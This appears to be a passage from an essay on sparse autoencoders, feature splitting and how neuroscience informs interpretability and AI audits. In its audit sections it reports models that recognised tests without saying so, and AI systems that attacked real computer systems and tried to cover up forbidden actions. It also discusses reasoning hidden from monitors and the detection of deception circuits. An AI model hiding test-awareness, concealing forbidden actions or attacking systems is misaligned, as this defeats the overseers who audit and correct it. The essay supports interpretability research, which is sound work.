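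Larger dictionaries divided broad features into narrower ones, an effect the team called feature splitting. Their best example involves Base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The 512-feature dictionary had one Base64 feature, and the 4,096-feature dictionary had three. One of the three responded more to letters. Another responded more to digits and made the model less likely to predict that another digit would follow. This makes sense because the model reads text in chunks, and consecutive digits would normally be in the same chunk.

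The last of the three Base64 features seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to the Base64 code for six spaces. It turned out to fire on Base64 that encodes ordinary text. This is good evidence that SAEs can reveal things nobody thought to look for. But the dictionary with 16,384 features had many more Base64 features, so it is hard to say how many the model "really" has.

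According to the paper's statement of contributions, Bricken "initially implemented and advocated for" SAEs at Anthropic. He and Adly Templeton then did the research needed to make them work, including developing a way to revive features that had stopped firing. Bricken also ran the automated ratings. Tom Henighan led the project, and Chris Olah, Joshua Batson and Jermyn wrote most of the text.

Bricken had just worked with Olshausen, so he was well placed to champion the method, but the idea did not depend on him. Anthropic had proposed dictionary learning to deal with superposition in 2022, before he arrived. Lee Sharkey and colleagues had also applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer, and the Anthropic team credits them for focusing on the approach. *Towards monosemanticity*, Anthropic's web summary of the paper, traces the work to neuroscience, machine learning and statistics.

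### How well the features have held up

An SAE could produce features that are easy to interpret but reveal little about the model. They might only reflect patterns in the text, for example, or have no effect on what the model does. Bricken and colleagues tested the first possibility by shuffling the model's weights and training an SAE on the result. Many of its features fired on a single word, and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. This suggests that the original model's training had added structure beyond the patterns in the text. The single-word features also show that a feature can be easy to label without revealing anything the model has learned.

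Ablation and steering are better tests, because the SAE isn't trained on how its features affect the model's output. The features passed both in the one-layer model. Replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction also preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. But a one-layer model is an easy case, because features affect its output almost directly. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that this made their results less likely to carry over to deeper models, though other researchers had already found interpretable features in those.

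SAEs have been less successful as practical tools. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using SAEs on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. That December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced a wider move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to solving safety problems directly. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said one influence was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. Poor results on practical tasks weaken the case for spending so much effort on extracting features, though they don't prove that the features are unreal.

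Another possibility is that some concepts aren't single directions. The days of the week, for example, might form a circle. An SAE would have to approximate the circle with separate features, and a larger dictionary would divide it into smaller pieces. Bricken and colleagues suggested that this might explain why features keep splitting. If so, there may be no correct number of features.

The most direct challenge, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, concerns the neurons that SAEs were supposed to replace. It argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in an image model that seemed to hide a car feature among neurons for dogs. He now says that no later part of the network reads that combination, so nothing was hidden there. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping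 its size and training data the same, and almost all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

Cammarata thinks many neurons that look polysemantic started with one idea and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". From early checks of Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, he estimates that about 90% of cases had one main job and 2–4% remained unexplained. The samples are small, and the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the rater includes, but they still differ greatly from the median score of 0 in 2023.

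Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some practical support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Working in Anthropic's fellows programme, they found that individual neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, so successful steering is weak evidence for SAE features in particular. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to do so. The features from 2023 were still far easier to interpret than the neurons of the same small model, but superposition may be a less general problem than Bricken's team thought.

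### From features to audits

Bricken and colleagues hoped that a good set of features would let developers monitor a model for specific features, including safety-relevant ones. Developers would need to know which features to watch. The alignment audits Bricken has since worked on are more open-ended, because the investigator doesn't know in advance what is wrong.

Anthropic's newer tools for this still use an autoencoder, but they describe activations in ordinary language instead of as a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of the language model under study. One describes an activation in writing, and the other tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. They train both copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. Bricken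 is not an author of the paper, but the method is closely related to the SAEs he championed.

In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, automated auditors had to investigate a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Auditors with the new tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

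A written description is much easier to use than thousands of unlabelled features, but it could read well and still be wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the text to be faithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used other methods to check their findings from the Claude audit.

In December 2026, Bricken's old team formally changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

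One reason is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can't rely on reading it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations directly. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. These priorities bring the team closer to the auditing work Bricken had already moved to.

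## What training in neuroscience brings to interpretability

On the podcast, Bricken told Patel that computational neuroscientists should work on interpretability because a language model is like an "alien brain" and "you have access to everything in it". Researchers can give it the same input again and get the same activations, because chance comes in only at the end, when the model draws a word from the probabilities it has computed. They can also ablate as much of it as they like.

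Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar appeal in 2026 at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a blog post by a neuroscientist who attended, he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so people who can't understand the models probably can't understand brains either. The audience received the talk poorly and applauded an openly hostile question. The blogger thought Olah was right but had misjudged his audience, since she herself is "probably still more interested in worm intelligence".

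Both pitches are about what neuroscientists could get from language models. Their contribution to interpretability is less obvious, but they might bring experimental habits, concepts for describing what a network represents, or a stricter standard for what counts as an explanation.

### Brains and networks compared

Olah had already made the comparison in detail in an essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He writes that he doesn't "know anything much about actual neuroscience", but that his job seems much easier than a neuroscientist's. These are his main reasons:

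| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Some neurons, a limited number of stimuli, and noise | Every neuron, millions of stimuli, no noise |
| Wiring | Mapping the connections is a huge project, and the map lacks their strengths | Every connection and weight is available |
| Size of early vision | About 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex | About 1,000 distinct neurons in InceptionV1, an image model |
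| Finding what a neuron detects | Researchers can design a stimulus only with an artificial network as a stand-in | Researchers can start from random noise and adjust the image until the neuron fires strongly |
| Intervening | Optogenetics, which controls neurons with light, can silence or activate some of them | Researchers can change any activation or weight |
| Sharing | Every animal has different neurons, and researchers soon lose access to them | Different labs can study the same neuron in the same model |

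Olah is also glad that he doesn't have to weigh each experiment's value against an animal's suffering, though he thinks artificial networks may one day deserve moral consideration too.

Some of these advantages are smaller for language models. InceptionV1 repeats the same detectors at every position in a picture, so it has few distinct neurons and researchers need to study each one only once. A small team can study 1,000 neurons by hand, but not the 131,072 features in the largest dictionary from Anthropic's one-layer model. Building a revealing input from noise is also harder with text, because a word can't change gradually as a pixel can.

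Developers also know what they trained a network to do, whereas neuroscientists have to work out what a brain region is for. But He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that this knowledge is of limited use. Saying that a language model predicts the next word is like saying that a brain exists to produce more offspring. Both statements may be true, but they explain little about particular abilities.

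### Concepts from the brain

Neuroscientists describe a visual neuron by its receptive field, meaning the part of the scene and the kind of pattern that make it fire. Olah's early work described the neurons of image models in much the same way. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he says that some of the simpler visual features match results from neuroscience. His team also found "multimodal neurons", which respond to one concept in several forms, such as a person's face and written name. Researchers had previously seen such neurons only in humans. Neuroscientists used to joke about a "grandmother cell" that would fire only for your grandmother, until they found similarly specific cells in human brains in the early 2000s.

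Neuroscience gave interpretability researchers the idea of looking for neurons that respond to a single concept, and a reason to take such neurons seriously when they found them. But most neurons in a language model respond to more than one concept. Neuroscientists have the same problem, which they call mixed selectivity, and many now study population codes, in which the pattern across many neurons carries the information.

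He et al. recommend the methods that neuroscientists use to study population codes, but one of the usual assumptions would have been a hindrance. Neuroscientists typically look for a few underlying factors that explain the activity of many neurons. He et al. note that researchers use an SAE for roughly the opposite purpose, to find more factors than there are neurons. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, could have given Bricken's team at most 512 directions from the 512 neurons of their small model, while the SAE they focused on had 4,096 features. Sparse coding also came from neuroscience, so a neuroscientist's training could have led to either approach.

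Interpretability has also drawn on computing. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares the model to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the program's code and the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the researcher's job is to reverse engineer the program. A programmer could arrive at much of the field this way without any interest in brains.

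Concepts can also narrow what people look for. Patel worried that Bricken had no alternative account of what happens inside models, so he might be wrong without knowing how. Bricken replied that other hypotheses existed, but he had worked on superposition for years and was "less sympathetic to these other approaches". Cammarata later found that many supposedly confusing neurons have one main function, which suggests Patel was right to worry.

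### Lesions, probes and controls

Ablating part of a neural network is like lesioning part of a brain, and it can mislead researchers in similar ways. Bricken gave Patel the example of a circuit that completes sentences such as "Mary and Jim went to the store, Jim gave the object to" with "Mary". If researchers ablate the circuit, other attention heads perform its function instead. Someone who removed one head and saw no change might wrongly conclude that it did nothing.

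Neuroscientists know to watch for backups when they ablate part of a model, because healthy parts of a brain can take over from damaged ones. A brain usually needs time to reorganise, but a model's backup attention heads can take over on the same run, with no change to the weights. Patel asked what this meant for safety, since researchers might find one circuit for deception and miss another. Bricken answered that they can keep ablating until they find the backups too. This is nearly impossible in a brain but feasible in a model, if researchers have a good test for the behaviour.

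Neuroscientists also have long experience with decoders, which are simple models trained to read information from neural activity. Interpretability researchers call them probes. According to He and colleagues, a probe can succeed by picking up something that is only correlated with the information it is supposed to find. Even if the information is there, the network may not use it. Researchers can check whether a language model uses it by changing the model's activations. In one experiment that He and colleagues describe, researchers used a probe to find how a model had represented the structure of an ambiguous sentence, and altering that representation changed the model's prediction.

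Some useful experiments need no access to a network's internals. In psychophysics, researchers show people simple, artificial stimuli to isolate one ability. Geirhos and colleagues tested image models in a similar way in 2018, using pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The models relied more on texture than on shape, and the researchers used this result to design training that reduced the bias.

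Someone trained in neuroscience will probably think of these controls sooner, but machine learning researchers have often learned them on the job. Olah's essay mentions one group that removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating neurons, and another that made a game-playing agent blind to one type of enemy.

### Levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that a system that processes information can be explained at three levels. He and colleagues illustrate them with a cash register. The computational level is what the register does, which is addition. The algorithmic level is how it adds, for example by adding the last digits first and carrying. The implementation level is the physical parts that perform these steps, such as gears or silicon.

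Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, propose a similar scheme with an extra level for the basic operations that make up an algorithm. They work through how a model might recall that Paris is the capital of France:

- **Computational problem:** given a subject (France) and a relation (capital), return the missing attribute (Paris).
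- **Algorithm:** boost the attributes linked to France, those linked to capitals, and those linked to both together. Combine the results and pick the highest.
- **Basic operation:** look up each boost in a memory of keys and values, an arrangement much like SDM's addresses and pointers.
- **Implementation:** find the feed-forward or attention layers that hold this memory.

Vilas and colleagues complain that many researchers stop once they have located a part of the model that affects the behaviour. They cite work showing that finding where a model seems to hold a fact doesn't reliably tell you how to edit the fact. They think a full account of the model's steps might have kept researchers from assuming that it does. They also want "severe tests", which an explanation would probably fail if it were wrong. The test in which Bricken's team trained an SAE on a model with shuffled weights is a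 good example.

Bricken and colleagues apply Marr's levels of analysis to deception. They would first ask what counts as deception in an AI system and what makes a model lie or tell the truth, then how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and only then look for the circuits. They say that most interpretability research has started with the circuits.

Bricken made a very similar distinction on the podcast without mentioning Marr. He told Patel that he wanted a circuit specific to the model deciding to deceive someone maliciously, rather than one that fires when the model thinks about another person's mind to help write a better email, or when it merely recognises that deception has occurred. A detector that confused these cases would give constant false alarms, so it is important to settle the definition first.

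Levels of analysis are probably the most distinctive thing neuroscience offers interpretability, but there is little evidence that they help. Both papers argue for a framework and illustrate it, but neither compares projects that used the levels with projects that didn't.

### The microprocessor test

Any method for studying brains is hard to judge because there is no known right answer to check it against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) got around this by applying neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, from the processor family used in the Apple I and an early Atari console. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and its "behaviours" were the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

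| Method | Result | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each transistor in turn | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | Transistors carry out simple operations, and none is specific to a game |
| Measuring what each transistor responds to | A few responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed | None of the five examples was directly related to brightness |
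| Testing whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | Correctly linked the registers, which hold data, to the accumulator, which holds results | Missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall* |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | These signals reveal little about how the chip processes information |

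Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods find interesting structure but give far less understanding than an engineering student gets from a course. The paper *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* calls the result "sobering".

The simulated chip is a problem for Bricken's pitch because researchers could also read it in full, rerun it exactly and damage any part of it, yet this was not enough for them to understand it. Vilas and colleagues draw a similar lesson from attempts to map every connection in the brain, which were expected to explain thought but have so far achieved much less.

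But the chip study was also a hard test, because the simulation was too slow to play the games for long and Jonas and Kording only watched the chip start them. They suggest that they could have learned more by removing transistors if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can do something close to this by writing hundreds of sentences that differ only in who gives what to whom. They can also read the weights and work out what part of a network should do before testing it. A chip also differs from a brain or a trained network, as Jonas and Kording acknowledge.

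They also recommend testing methods on systems whose workings are known. Interpretability researchers have done this too, possibly independently. Some have trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where they know what mathematical structure to expect, and Anthropic has tested its automated auditors on models it deliberately misaligned.

### Are models too complex to explain from the bottom up?

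AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a more general objection. It responds partly to an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. According to the article, AI models are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from vast numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't track every molecule, and psychologists don't add up the contribution of every neuron.

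It also argues that an explanation short enough for a person to use, perhaps a paragraph, can't capture the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. If it could, developers wouldn't need such a large model. Such a short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

The article then reviews problems with earlier interpretability work. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one set of texts and a different one on another. Google DeepMind spent months tracing how its Chinchilla model did one task, and the explanation worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly. The article recommends working from the top down instead, starting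 with patterns of activity across many neurons that represent concepts such as honesty.

The best reply to the argument about length is that an explanation doesn't need to replace the model. An auditor usually has a narrower question, such as whether a model detected that it was being tested, and a short answer can be correct without covering everything else the model does. Unusual cases are harder. Talking to Patel, Bricken suggested watching for any feature that fires for the first time. This could flag a strange case before anyone understands it, but only if the dictionary has a feature for it.

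The article also described the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". That is no longer fair, since Anthropic's tools have revealed that a model it was about to release suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. But those tools describe a whole pattern of activations in words, which is closer to the article's top-down approach than to tracing circuits. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has also moved away from trying to fully reverse engineer models. The article was probably right to doubt that goal, but too pessimistic about what researchers could achieve without reaching it.

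Vilas and colleagues say that neuroscientists also argued over whether to work from the bottom up or the top down, and ended up needing both approaches. Researchers who work from the bottom up still make assumptions about which parts and behaviours to study, and those who work from the top down can fit a neat theory to the wrong mechanism.

### Training or selection?

Chris Olah's career is a good reason to doubt that interpretability researchers need a background in neuroscience. He knew little neuroscience when he helped found the field, though neuroscientists recognise many of its ideas. He also has no undergraduate degree. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he says the adults in his life became supportive only after he received a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship to work on his own projects. Douglas told Patel that Jeff Dean of Google had called Olah one of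 his most important hires, and that the hire began with a cold email.

Patel also said that AI labs, especially Anthropic, hire "total outsiders, physicists or whatever", who soon make important contributions. He doubted this could happen in a biology lab. If he is right, interpretability is young enough that a quick learner from almost any technical field can catch up, and the particular field matters less.

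Bricken doesn't claim much expertise in neuroscience. When Patel asked how many dimensions the brain's equivalent of a transformer's residual stream might have, he said he was "not the world's greatest neuroscientist". He explained that he had worked in the field for a few years and mostly knew the cerebellum.

Selection probably explains a lot of what training in neuroscience seems to bring to interpretability. The Cosyne blogger has noticed that scientists interested in intelligence in general have mostly gone into AI, while those who want to understand animals and brains have stayed in neuroscience. AI also has much more money. The neuroscientists who move into interpretability are therefore not typical of their field. Many would have been drawn to AI whatever they had studied, and the labs choose the ones who can code and run experiments quickly.

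A fair test of what neuroscience training contributes would compare people with the same interests and technical skill who trained in different fields. Without one, it seems likely that the training affects which methods researchers choose more than whether they succeed.

### Taking the methods back to the brain

Ideas have also long moved from computing to neuroscience. Bricken and colleagues cite temporal difference learning, in which a system learns from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it received. Computer scientists developed it for planning problems, and neuroscientists later found neurons that signal this difference.

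Brains may also use superposition. Bricken told Patel that Olshausen expects to find a lot of it in little-studied parts of the brain. Textbooks describe the first visual area, V1, as detecting edges, but say much less about the next one, V2. Bricken thinks this is because researchers haven't been able to make sense of V2. He also argues that the real world is sparse in the way that favours superposition, so brains should use it too.

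This is plausible, but the fact that V2 is poorly understood is only weak evidence for it. Each V2 neuron could do one complicated thing that nobody has found the right images to reveal. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to record many neurons at once and look for features spread across them, which is the kind of task SAEs were designed for.

Researchers have started to use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in neuroscience. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) adds an SAE to POYO+, a transformer trained on brain recordings from 256 mice. The SAE keeps only the strongest few features active for each input, much as Bricken's sparse distributed memory (SDM) network did with its neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) uses SAEs to link artificial networks with brains.

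Brain recordings are harder to interpret than text. When a feature in a language model fires, researchers can read the words that triggered it. Recordings have no vocabulary, and patterns that hold across animals and sessions are hard to find. The features in *Beyond Black Boxes* also come from a transformer trained to model the recordings, so they may reflect how the transformer summarises the data more than how a mouse sees. To find out, researchers would have to stimulate the neurons behind a feature in the mouse itself, where they would lack most of the advantages on Olah's list.
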